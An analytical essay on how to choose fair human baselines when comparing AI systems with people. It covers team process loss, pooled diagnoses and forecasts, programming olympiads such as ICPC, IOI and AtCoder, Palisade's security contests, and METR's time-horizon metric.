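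Nederhand and colleagues suspect that some members made less effort because one person shared a screen and moved the students while the others could sit back. In the earlier experiment, everyone could move students at once. Nederhand and colleagues did not measure how much each member contributed or how long the groups took, so they could not test this explanation.

### Process loss, step by step

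A team's process loss is its shortfall from what its members could have achieved. Psychologists usually have to infer it from the final score, but Almaatouq and colleagues recorded the time of every move and could see where it arose. They divided each attempt into four stages.

| Stage | Teams compared with people working alone |
|---|---|
| From the start to a first solution | Faster at every level of complexity |
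| From there to the best solution found | Slower than the fastest and most efficient members on the simplest task, faster on the hardest |
| Searching on after the best solution | Longer at every level |
| Deciding to submit | Longer at every level |

Teams spent about the same extra time continuing to search and agreeing to stop on simple and complex tasks, but the time they saved in reaching their best solution grew with complexity. The extra time was therefore larger than the saving on simple tasks and smaller on complex ones. The reason for the saving is less clear. Teams may have divided the work, taken turns or settled more readily for a good enough solution, and the experiment could not separate these explanations.

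About 14% of the time, teams also failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. This is a pure process loss, since the better solution had been on everyone's screen.

Correcting that mistake would have narrowed the gap but not put the teams ahead. Teams tried more solutions than any of the selected individuals, tried them faster and explored a wider range, yet their best solutions were no better than those of the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues call this a puzzle and suggest that the best individuals may have understood the problem well enough to judge many arrangements in their heads. Saving the best solution automatically, or giving one member the power to end the task, might reduce the other losses, but the researchers tested neither.

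Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, analysed the same teams and found that the extra time teams spent communicating outweighed any gain in quality. Teams whose members took turns were considerably faster. Members' skill, measured in the first phase, predicted a team's results better than social perceptiveness, differences in skill and variety in thinking style combined. A team baseline therefore depends mainly on its members' skill, which a study leaves out if it reports only the team's size.

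Loss of effort is harder to see in a team of three than in a larger one. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* describes teams of up to 32 people who worked on a crisis map, which shows where help is needed after a disaster. People in teams made less effort than people working independently, partly because they chose easier and less productive parts of the job, but they collaborated more as the team grew. The largest teams still did better than an equal number of independent workers, which is a harder test than beating the best individual.

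### Teams of professionals

Participants in these experiments were mostly online workers and students, and their tasks took minutes. Hu and colleagues warn that laboratory tasks are short and self-contained and need little training, whereas teams in organisations do specialised work within long projects and in changing conditions. Estimating how often expert teams beat their best member requires evidence from people who already know the job and whose answers can be checked.

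The closest evidence comes from pair programming, in which two programmers work on the same code together. Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, hired 295 professional consultants from 29 companies in Norway, Sweden and the UK for one day, and had 99 work alone and the rest in 98 pairs. Hannay, Dyba and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of pair programming*, combined several experiments comparing pairs with solo programmers. Pairs produced slightly better work and finished moderately sooner, but used more total working time.

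If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen people is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above the average. By a common convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations and a medium one about 0.5. These averages therefore suggest that a pair would usually produce work of lower quality than the better of two people, but finish about as fast as the quicker of them. That resembles the result for room assignment, where teams matched the fastest member on the hardest task but not the highest-scoring one. The comparison is rough, because the experiments varied considerably and Hannay and colleagues found signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published. The true gain in quality may therefore be smaller.

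One day is also short for people who have to get used to working together. Vanhanen and Lassenius gave the same 400-hour project to three teams that programmed in pairs and two teams whose members programmed alone. The pairs needed much more effort for the first tasks, but later the difference was small. Because of this slow start, the pairs were less productive over the whole project, although their code had fewer defects. Five teams are too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern suggests that a test lasting an afternoon exaggerates how much cooperation slows down a team that will stay together for months. The FrontierMath teams, whose members were assigned by Epoch AI, had 4.5 hours.

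In *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015), an expert committee of the US National Academies judged that evidence from teams in other settings can help to improve science teams. That supports borrowing ideas about leadership or training, but it does not show that scientific teams outperform their best members by the same margin as teams in laboratory experiments.

There are reasons to expect expert teams to gain more than the teams in these experiments. Assigning students to rooms takes no special knowledge, so three people know much the same things about it, whereas a topologist and a number theorist can each solve problems that the other cannot. Projects that last for days also tend to have more parts that people can divide among themselves, and in *The Task Space*, tasks with more such parts tended to show a larger team advantage. And if the time spent reaching agreement stays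 roughly constant while the time saved by working together grows, as in the room assignments, longer problems should favour teams. But a problem that takes six working days is almost 500 times as long as one that takes six minutes, and nobody has measured whether the pattern holds for problems that long.

When time is limited, a team can score higher by working faster. In the room-assignment experiment, people usually finished well before the ten minutes were up, so a fast team gained no extra points. In the FrontierMath competition, time was short, so a team that could work on four problems at once would probably have solved more of them, even if no single answer was better than its best member's. On a test with many problems and little time, a team baseline may therefore be well above the best individual's score because of a speed advantage that would disappear if everyone had a week.

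Other differences favour the single expert. A colleague may need days to check a 40-page proof but only a second to check a word, so it takes longer to benefit from an answer being demonstrable. A junior colleague may also hesitate to correct a professor. Pairs and teams that need to be managed also lose time to meetings that a laboratory team of three never has to hold.

Teams do better relative to their best member when answers can be checked. This is the finding most likely to apply to experts, because it appears in children's arithmetic and students' logic puzzles as well as in the 20 tasks. Groups of three or more also beat the best individual at cracking letter codes, where every guess got definite feedback. The size of the advantage for experts is much less certain, because none of these studies compared a team of experts with the best of the same number of experts on problems that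 take days. For now, any estimate for such teams has to span a wide range, from a little below the best member, as with the pairs of programmers, to well above that person when the members know different things and can prove their answers to each other.

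## Combining judgments when the answer cannot yet be checked

Forecasts and many diagnoses cannot be checked at the time, so a group member who has the right answer cannot prove it to the others. Teams in *The Task Space* gained less under such uncertainty. Several experts can still do much better than one on these questions, because pooling their judgments cancels part of each person's error, even if nobody knows whose judgment was best.

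### Why averaging helps

Suppose three engineers estimate the cost of a bridge at 80, 110 and 125 million euros, and it ends up costing 108 million. They missed by 28, 2 and 17 million, or about 16 million on average. The mean of their estimates is 105 million, which is off by only 3 million, because one engineer guessed much too low and the others too high. The second engineer did slightly better than the mean, but nobody could have known that before the bridge was finished.

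The benefit depends on how far the judges make the same mistakes. Call the variance of one judge's error *s*² and the correlation between any two judges' errors *r*. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, everyone makes the same error. Suppose that *n* judges are equally good. The variance of the sum of their errors has *n* terms of *s*², one for each judge, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides its variance by *n*², so the average has a variance of

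[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. The table shows how much of one judge's error variance remains in the average.

| Correlation between errors | 2 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

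Averaging ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 leaves 55% of one judge's error variance, which makes the typical error about 26% smaller. Averaging two judges with unrelated errors leaves 50%, which is less than with any number of judges whose errors correlate at 0.5. An AI system with 70% of a single expert's error variance would typically be more accurate than any one of these experts, but less accurate than the average of five of them.

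The formula applies only when errors scatter around the truth and the judges are equally skilled. If all the engineers forgot to allow for inflation, their average would be too low however many of them there were. If one judge has an error variance of 1 and another a variance of 4, and their errors are unrelated, their average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better judge alone. Giving the better judge four fifths of the weight would reduce it to 0.8, but that requires a track record that shows who is better.

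Discussion can change both the size of the errors and their correlation. People who talk may copy each other, which raises *r*, but they may also find a better method, which lowers *s*². In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford describes experiments in which people estimated quantities few of them would know, such as the height of a famous building. In a 2018 experiment, groups of five that talked briefly were more accurate than the average of a much larger crowd who had answered separately. In a later study, groups of four did better if they split the question into parts, for example by estimating the number of storeys and the height of each, than if they compared their first guesses. The gain was a modest 0.26 standard deviations, and Stafford considers the 30 groups in each condition too few. Groups using this method together also did better than the average of people using it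 alone. A pooled baseline of experts who never met may therefore understate what the same experts could do after a conversation.

### Diagnoses pooled from several doctors

Diagnoses can't be averaged like numbers, so researchers pool ranked lists of them. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students write up cases from their own practice for others to solve. Each user worked alone and listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The researchers gave the first diagnosis on each list a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then added up each diagnosis's weights across the group. A list counted as correct if one of its top three entries matched the case author's answer.

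Suppose one doctor lists a torn aorta and then a heart attack, a second lists the same two in reverse, and a third lists a clot in the lung and then a torn aorta. If a diagnosis gets 1 point for each first place and half a point for each second place, the torn aorta gets 2 points, the heart attack 1.5 and the clot 1. The torn aorta comes first although only one doctor thought it the most likely.

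Individual users diagnosed 62.5% of the cases correctly. Pooled lists from two users got 75% right, from five about 80%, and from nine 85.6%, so more than half of the gain came from adding the second person. These scores allowed three answers, but when Barnett and colleagues took one diagnosis from each user and accepted only the top one from the pool, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

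Pooled answers from people in other fields were also more accurate than individual specialists' answers. The 54 specialists who solved cases in their specialty got 66.3% right, while pairs of people from other fields, who did not confer, got 77.7% and groups of nine got 85.5%. An AI system that scored 75% would therefore beat the average specialist but not the average pair of non-specialists.

These figures are well below what the same people would reach with an answer key. If two people each had an independent 62.5% chance of being right on every case, at least one would be right 86% of the time, but the pooled pairs reached 75%. It took nine users to reach 86%. Some cases are hard for everybody, and a pooled list has room for only three of the six or more diagnoses that two doctors may suggest.

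Pooling lists can produce the right diagnosis even when most doctors are wrong, because their wrong answers may differ. If three of nine doctors name the right disease and the other six name six different wrong ones, the right disease ranks first. But if those six all suspect the same common illness, that illness ranks first, which is the equivalent of a high *r* in the averaging formula.

The participants do not represent experienced doctors well, since only 21% had finished their training, 59% were residents or fellows and 20% were medical students. The shortage of experienced doctors probably matters less than it seems, because fully trained doctors scored 63.9% and residents and fellows 65.5%. A greater limitation is that the cases were written summaries, in which the author had already selected the important findings. Barnett and colleagues call for further study in a clinical setting.

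Pooling could also suit general practice, where doctors see all kinds of illness. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, simulated groups of general practitioners and also tested pooling alongside a computerised decision-support system. Doctors describe the same disease in different words, which can make pooling difficult in practice. In the 2019 work, a single doctor matched all the answers by hand. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* instead uses software to map each diagnosis to a code in a shared medical vocabulary, and tests this on 1,333 cases with groups of up to ten people. With that software, clinics could pool doctors' diagnoses routinely, much as breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram.

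An AI model might improve a pool of doctors' judgments more than another doctor would, if it makes different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two equally accurate doctors estimate the probability of a disease, and their errors correlate at 0.5. Averaging their estimates leaves 75% of one doctor's error variance. If an equally accurate model replaces the second doctor, and its errors correlate with the first doctor's at only 0.2, averaging leaves 60%, the same as averaging five doctors whose errors correlate at 0.5. This gain would disappear if the model had learned the same habits as the doctors from the same textbooks. A model that is no more accurate than one doctor could therefore still improve the combined estimate, but a test that only ranks the two would not show this.

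### Microsoft's system and 21 doctors working alone

In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system was four times as accurate as experienced doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test made from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The participant, a person or an AI system, asks questions, orders medical tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. This is closer to a doctor's work than diagnosing from a written summary, because the participant has to decide what to find out. The researchers could also compare what each side spent on medical tests.

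Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors with different roles. With OpenAI's o3 model, it got 80% of the cases right. The human baseline was 20%, the average score of 21 generalist doctors who worked without colleagues or reference sources.

Adding more doctors of the same kind would probably not have closed this gap. If each doctor had an independent 20% chance of solving each case, it would take eight of them for at least one to be right on 80% of cases, and a grader with the answer key would have to pick out the correct answers. The group would need to be larger without the key, or if the doctors all failed on the same cases. So the main weakness of the comparison is the doctors' working conditions and specialties, not their number.

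It is hard to tell how much the human group would have gained from better conditions. On GPQA's science questions, specialists far outscored people from other fields. In the Human Diagnosis Project, specialists scored only 2.4 points more than non-specialists, but the cases were ordinary teaching cases and participants could give up to three answers. Journals publish cases like those in Microsoft's test because they are puzzling, so a specialist who has seen the rare disease before may have a much larger advantage on them.

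Because the cases are published, a doctor with a search engine might have found the answer itself, and the test would then have measured searching instead of diagnosis. That is a reason to bar search engines, but not textbooks or colleagues. Microsoft could have let the doctors use a fixed set of reference works, or consult one specialist, without exposing the published answers.

Simulated teamwork also accounted for part of the AI's score. By simulating a team, MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. Without those 11 points, the AI would still be far ahead of the doctors, but they had no chance to make a similar gain through real teamwork. Barnett and colleagues note that hospitals routinely use team rounds, case conferences and tumour boards.

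The comparison supports the claim that the system solves difficult published cases much better than a lone generalist who relies on memory. It can represent care where patients have access only to such a doctor. It can't show that the system would beat a hospital, which would refer most of these patients to specialists. It also provides little evidence about everyday medicine, where most patients have common illnesses and a generalist would be right much more than 20% of the time.

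### Ten professional forecasters and ten bots

In forecasting, researchers have compared AI systems with professionals who could consult each other. The website Metaculus asks people and AI programs, or bots, to predict events such as election results and petrol prices. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest in early 2026 between ten professional forecasters and ten bots on 99 questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led the next round by 0.26 points per question, which is far too small a lead to be statistically significant.

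A team's forecast for a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the team's forecast is the median probability for each option, rescaled so that the options add up to 100%. For a numerical question, it is the average of the members' probability distributions. If an event happens, the bots' score against the Pros is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the Pros'. For example, if the Pros gave the event a probability of 70% and the bots gave it 60%, the bots score −15.4.

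The last column of the table illustrates each season's average score with an example. It shows what probability the bots would have given an event that happened, if the Pros had given it a 70% chance and the resulting score matched the season's average.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Pros' lead statistically significant | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes | 62.5% |
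| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no | 69.8% |

The summer result does not prove that the teams are equal. The p-value Wilson gives, 0.935, implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so either the Pros or the bots could really be about 6 points better. The result still excludes a gap as large as the one in 2025.

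The gap between the bots and the Pros had, if anything, grown through the first half of 2025, and then it almost vanished within a year. Metaculus has picked the bot team the same way since the first quarter of 2025, so a change in selection method can't explain this. Pooling the bots' forecasts explains little of it. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, which would already have closed most of the 20-point gap, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

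Better models and better software around them probably explain most of the bots' improvement. The ten best independent bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model. Metaculus also enters simple bots that run a single prompt, for comparison. These fell from 2nd of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 to 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers built more elaborate programs.

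In spring, the Pros had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. They were therefore an interacting team whose final forecasts Metaculus pooled, while the bots resembled a nominal group. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half before a question closed, so they may have had fresher news than a Pro who had not updated an earlier forecast. Metaculus picked the Pros for their past record and the bots for their results on the tournament's other questions. This was fair because neither team was chosen for lucky results on the questions that counted.

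In spring, the bot team's results began to decline beyond ten bots, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The larger teams did worse because the bots differed in skill but all got the same weight. The same problem affects human baselines. The median of ten professionals is a high standard, and adding two hundred hobbyists could lower it.

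The Pros did better individually than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten ranked above every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Each Pro could read the other nine's forecasts before a question closed, so their individual forecasts may already have included some of the benefit of pooling. If so, taking the median would help the Pros only a little. It would help the bots more, because they could not see each other's work.

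### Single entrants in the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, the first AI win in the tournament, the news agency AFP reported. Metaculus describes the Cup as its most popular tournament for people. Bots can enter but cannot win prizes. The Cup ranks individual entrants by total score and does not combine the human forecasts into a team forecast.

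Winning such a contest is strong evidence that a bot is among the best forecasters, but weak evidence that it is the best. A season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and the more entrants there are, the more likely luck is to decide the winner. The lead also changed hands late in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that on 20 August a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588. At least one more bot must have overtaken both people in the last weeks. De Neufville works with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring Cup.

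A large field can make a ranking look better than it is. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot Metaculus ran in its spring 2026 Cup came 33rd among 1,130 people, which is in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which is in the lower half. Most of the 1,130 were hardly competing, because people who answer only a handful of questions have little chance to collect points.

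Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the Cup and ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced the ForecastBench result in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

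Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the human baseline in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, it argued, working largely alone and rarely updating them, while the AI systems had kept improving. The superforecasters' median is a pooled score, but it comes from a nominal group, and comparing it with forecasts on newer questions requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in this argument, but the weakness is real, because a score from July 2024 can't show how the same people would do today with newer tools and a chance to talk to each other.

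Much of that objection does not apply to Metaculus' Pros, who forecast the same questions as the bots at the same time and could read each other's reasoning. The bot team's near-tie with them therefore supports Alexander's "equal" better than either result he cites. His "beat" is harder to support, because the four best individual forecasters in the same summer were all human. These results also cover only the usual kind of question. Alexander says researchers still have to learn how well AI handles conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

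## Contests against human teams, and what each side was given

In a programming contest, a judge tests each submitted program and accepts or rejects it, so it is clear which problems each side solved. But the two sides may have had different resources. A team of students may share one computer, while an AI developer can run many copies of a model at once, and contest rules cover only some of these differences.

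### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

Under the World Finals rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each team of three university students shares one computer for five hours. Team members may talk only to each other and to contest staff, and they may not bring electronic devices. The judges tell a team whether each submission is accepted and, if not, what kind of failure occurred. Teams rank by the number of problems they solve, and lower total time breaks ties. Total time is the sum, over solved problems, of the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected submission to that problem.

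At the finals in Baku in September 2025, 139 teams faced 12 problems. OpenAI and Google entered AI systems alongside them. The table combines the AI systems' results with the human standings from CPHOF, an archive of programming contests.

| Entrant | Problems solved | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system | 12 | |
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1,478 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | 677 |
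| University of Tokyo | 10 | 1,116 |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 1,425 |
| Tsinghua University | 9 | 865 |

OpenAI received the problems in the same PDF format as the students and sent its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The judge accepted the first submission on 11 problems and the ninth on the hardest one. OpenAI's researchers, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), said the models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

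Eight rejected submissions would cost a team 160 penalty minutes. They could not have changed OpenAI's rank, because no other entrant solved 12 problems.

Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google's system worked remotely and started ten minutes after the students. Even if its 677-minute total excludes the late start, adding ten minutes for each of the ten problems it solved gives 777, still well ahead of Tokyo. For each problem, several Gemini agents proposed solutions, ran tests and then improved their programs using all the agents' attempts. ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct but did not review the system that produced them.

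Gemini solved Problem C, which no university team solved, within half an hour. The winners from St. Petersburg solved 11 problems, so they must have solved all the others. Between them, the 139 teams therefore also solved 11, no more than the best team alone. At the FrontierMath competition, by contrast, the eight teams' combined score was almost twice the average team's. OpenAI's system beat both the best university team and the teams' combined score, while Gemini beat every team except the winners.

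There is no 2026 result to compare with these. A July draft of ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026) put the next World Finals in Dubai on 19 November 2026, but ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

### One submission, nine submissions and many drafts

A pass@k score counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts solves it. OpenAI's system solved 11 problems at pass@1 and 12 at pass@9. The winning team also solved 11, although it may have needed more than one submission for some of them.

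Extra attempts can raise a model's score substantially. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving the problem at least once is 30% at pass@1, 66% at pass@3 and 94% at pass@8 (1 − 0.7⁸). If half of the people given one attempt solve the problem, the model does worse than they do at pass@1 and much better at pass@8. On a whole test the gain is usually smaller, because repeated attempts tend to solve the same problems, as the FrontierMath teams did.

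A pass@k score, like a combined score, depends on somebody who can recognise the correct attempt. At ICPC the judge does this, and human teams can use the judge in the same way.

A system can also make many attempts before it submits anything. If the same model writes eight drafts and submits one at random, its chance of success stays at 30%. If it always submits a correct draft when there is one, its chance rises to 94%, and if it does this four times out of five, its chance is 75%. Someone who sees only the submission would take all three for pass@1. Programmers can run a draft on test cases, which makes bad drafts easier to reject, so a set of copies comes closer to "truth wins" in programming than it would in writing advertisements.

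At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where secondary-school pupils compete individually, the amount of computing a model uses can decide whether it reaches a gold-medal score. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describes a method that generates, evaluates and refines many solutions to each problem. On the 2025 problems, it raised a small trained model's score from 291 to 468 points, when a gold medal required 438.3. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026) also reports scores that rise steadily with computing. Its method generates many programs, groups them by how they behave, ranks the groups and takes turns submitting from them, so that a limited number of submissions covers as many different ideas as possible.

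At IOI 2026, a larger system built by Ginsburg's team scored 535.4 out of 600. The best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a score also reported in Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the pupils, but those limits did not cover computing. Its 37-point lead is much smaller than the 177 points that extra computing had added to the small model a year earlier, so the system might not have finished first with only a few drafts per problem. The result still supports the claim that the system, with all its computing, outscored the best of nearly 400 selected pupils in the same time.

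### AtCoder 2026: twelve of the best individuals

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan are for individuals who are among the world's best competitive programmers. In the heuristic division, contestants write a program for one open-ended problem and try to get the highest score, since finding a perfect solution is usually infeasible. In the algorithm division, they find exact and efficient solutions to mathematically difficult problems.

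In 2025, an OpenAI model led the heuristic final for much of its ten hours, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it and won. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division at the time, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year later, OpenAI's system beat every human finalist in both divisions.

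The organisers of the 2026 heuristic final had chosen a problem meant to suit people. The system won by so much that Psyho guessed people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. His guess is the only available estimate of the margin in human working time. If he is right, the result depends on the deadline, because the AI beat everyone in a two-day contest but some of the same people might reach its score in a week. His guess doesn't cover what the AI would achieve in that week, or how much time a team would need.

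People and programs may not have had equal working time over the two days. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* let contestants resubmit without penalty after five minutes, except between 22:00 and 08:00. People have to sleep during that break, but a program could keep searching for better solutions unless another rule prevented it.

The algorithm division lasted seven hours and had five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*). OpenAI's system solved all five, for 8,300 points. The best human, tour1st, scored 4,300, and no human solved Problem C or Problem E, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). To score 4,300, tour1st must have solved the other three, which were the only problems any of the 12 finalists solved. As at ICPC, pooling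 all the humans' solutions would only match the best human score.

The same 12 people might have done better as a team by combining partial solutions, as in Lorge and Solomon's two-stage model. AtCoder's result shows that the system beats 12 of the best programmers working separately for seven hours, but not that it would beat them working together.

After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Each failed submission added five minutes to its time, but time only affects the ranking of entrants with equal points. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that scales up the computing it uses, and that it had no internet access. OpenAI sponsored the event.

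The cost of that computing would help readers judge the comparison. For a different AtCoder heuristic contest, Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, reported that its agent generated programs in parallel at a total cost of about $1,300. That would pay for about 11 hours of a person's work at the $119 an hour that the TasteVal experts earned. An AI entrant can therefore cost about as much as a human contestant, or much more if the developer runs more copies.

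### What the two sides would have to share

At the ICPC finals, the judge treated the programs of AI systems and human teams alike, and both sides had five hours, but most of their other resources differed or are unknown.

| Resource | University team | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 penalty minutes per rejected submission on a solved problem | Up to nine submissions by OpenAI, plus an unknown number of drafts |
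| Parallel copies | Three people, one computer | Several Gemini agents per problem; two OpenAI models writing solutions |
| Elapsed time | Five hours | Five hours |
| Labour hours | 15 person-hours | Total running time of all copies unknown |
| Computing cost | One ordinary computer | Unknown |
| Tools | Compilers and approved reference material | Tools for running code; no internet for OpenAI |
| Contact with others | Team members and contest staff | Gemini agents used each other's attempts |

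No contest could equalise elapsed time, labour hours and cost all at once. If both sides get the same elapsed time, the developer can work faster by running more copies of the model. If both sides get the same labour hours, somebody has to decide how many hours of human work count as equal to one hour of a model's running time, and a model can write a program in the time a student needs to read the question. Equal cost is easier to define, but it depends on wages and on the price of computing, which changes quickly. Organisers can at least fix elapsed time and the number of submissions, and developers can report the number of copies and drafts and the total cost, so that readers can make the other comparisons themselves.

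The human group chosen for comparison with a set of AI agents should depend on how the agents work. Gemini's agents read and improved each other's programs, as a team would, so the three students are a reasonable comparison. The students are at a disadvantage, though, because they share one computer and only one of them can type and test at a time, while each agent has its own terminal. Three students with three computers would be a closer match. If a developer instead runs eight copies that never exchange anything and uses the answer key to pick out the correct result, the matching human score is the combined score of eight people who worked separately. A single run that gives a single answer should be compared with one person.

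Copies of one model tend to solve the same problems, so a hundred copies are less varied than a hundred experts. A developer who wants a fair contest should not treat the two groups as equivalent, because the copies may be closer to one expert with a lot of time and many chances to start again.

### Palisade's security contests: choosing which teams to compare

The way results are summarized after a contest can affect the verdict as much as the rules. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, let AI agents compete in two security contests, in which teams solve puzzles and submit a hidden code word to prove they solved each one. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports the results.

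In the first contest, about 150 human teams and six or seven AI teams (The Decoder gives both numbers) had 48 hours to solve 20 tasks. Four AI teams solved 19 tasks, and the best finished in the top 5% of the field. Palisade also plotted tasks solved over time, and the medians for the top three AI agents and the top ten human teams rose almost together.

That chart leaves out at least half of the AI entrants. Its AI line is the median of the top three agents, which is the second-best of six or seven. Its human line is the median of the top ten teams, which lies between the fifth- and sixth-best of 150. If agents and human teams were equally good on average, with scores on the same bell curve, the AI line should be about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the human line about 1.8. The AI line was not far below the human one, so the typical AI entrant must have been much stronger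 than the typical human team. In this respect, the chosen medians understate how well the agents did.

In other respects the choice flatters the AI agents. A client who had to pick one agent before the contest might have chosen one that Palisade left out. The chart also represents the best human teams by a median, which four or five of them exceed, although The Decoder reports that the best teams kept pace with the AI. The leading entrants solved nearly all of the 20 tasks, so there was little room for any team to show that it was better, except by being faster. The headline that AI agents outperform human teams is true of most of the 150 teams, but the medians support a near-tie with the strong ones.

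The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 harder tasks and nearly 18,000 human players. The best of four AI agents solved 20 tasks and came 859th. Palisade put that in the top 10% of all teams and the top 21% of active ones, which implies roughly 8,600 teams, about 4,100 of them active. If Palisade had used the same medians as before, humans would have clearly won, because more than 800 teams finished ahead of every agent.

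Tools account for part of the difference. Competitors could solve the first contest's tasks on their own machines, but many of the later tasks required interaction with other computers, and developers had built most of the agents for local work. Preparation also varied. One AI team spent about 500 hours building its agent, while another spent 17 hours adjusting instructions for existing agents. The top human players credited years of practice. The 48 hours exclude this preparation for both humans and AI.

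Palisade also measured the difficulty of tasks by how long they took human teams. In Cyber Apocalypse, the agents had an even chance of solving tasks that took the top 1% of human teams about 78 minutes. If Palisade had timed average teams instead, and those teams had taken three times as long, the same performance would have been reported as an even chance on tasks of almost four hours.

### How METR turns human time into a score

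METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this kind of measurement well known with its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the metric.

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do them and records how long they take. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If a model succeeds on 90% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take two hours and 10% of those that take 16 hours, its time horizon is two hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model itself may need only a few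 minutes for a two-hour task.

METR counts only the times of individuals who succeed. If one professional finishes a task in two hours, another in eight, and a third gives up, METR takes the geometric mean of the two successes, which is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8). On tasks that many people fail, the recorded time is therefore shorter than what an employer should expect to pay for. But the professionals don't know the project beforehand, and a colleague who had worked on the same software for years might need much less time. A two-hour horizon compares the model with a capable newcomer working alone, not with the best person or a team.

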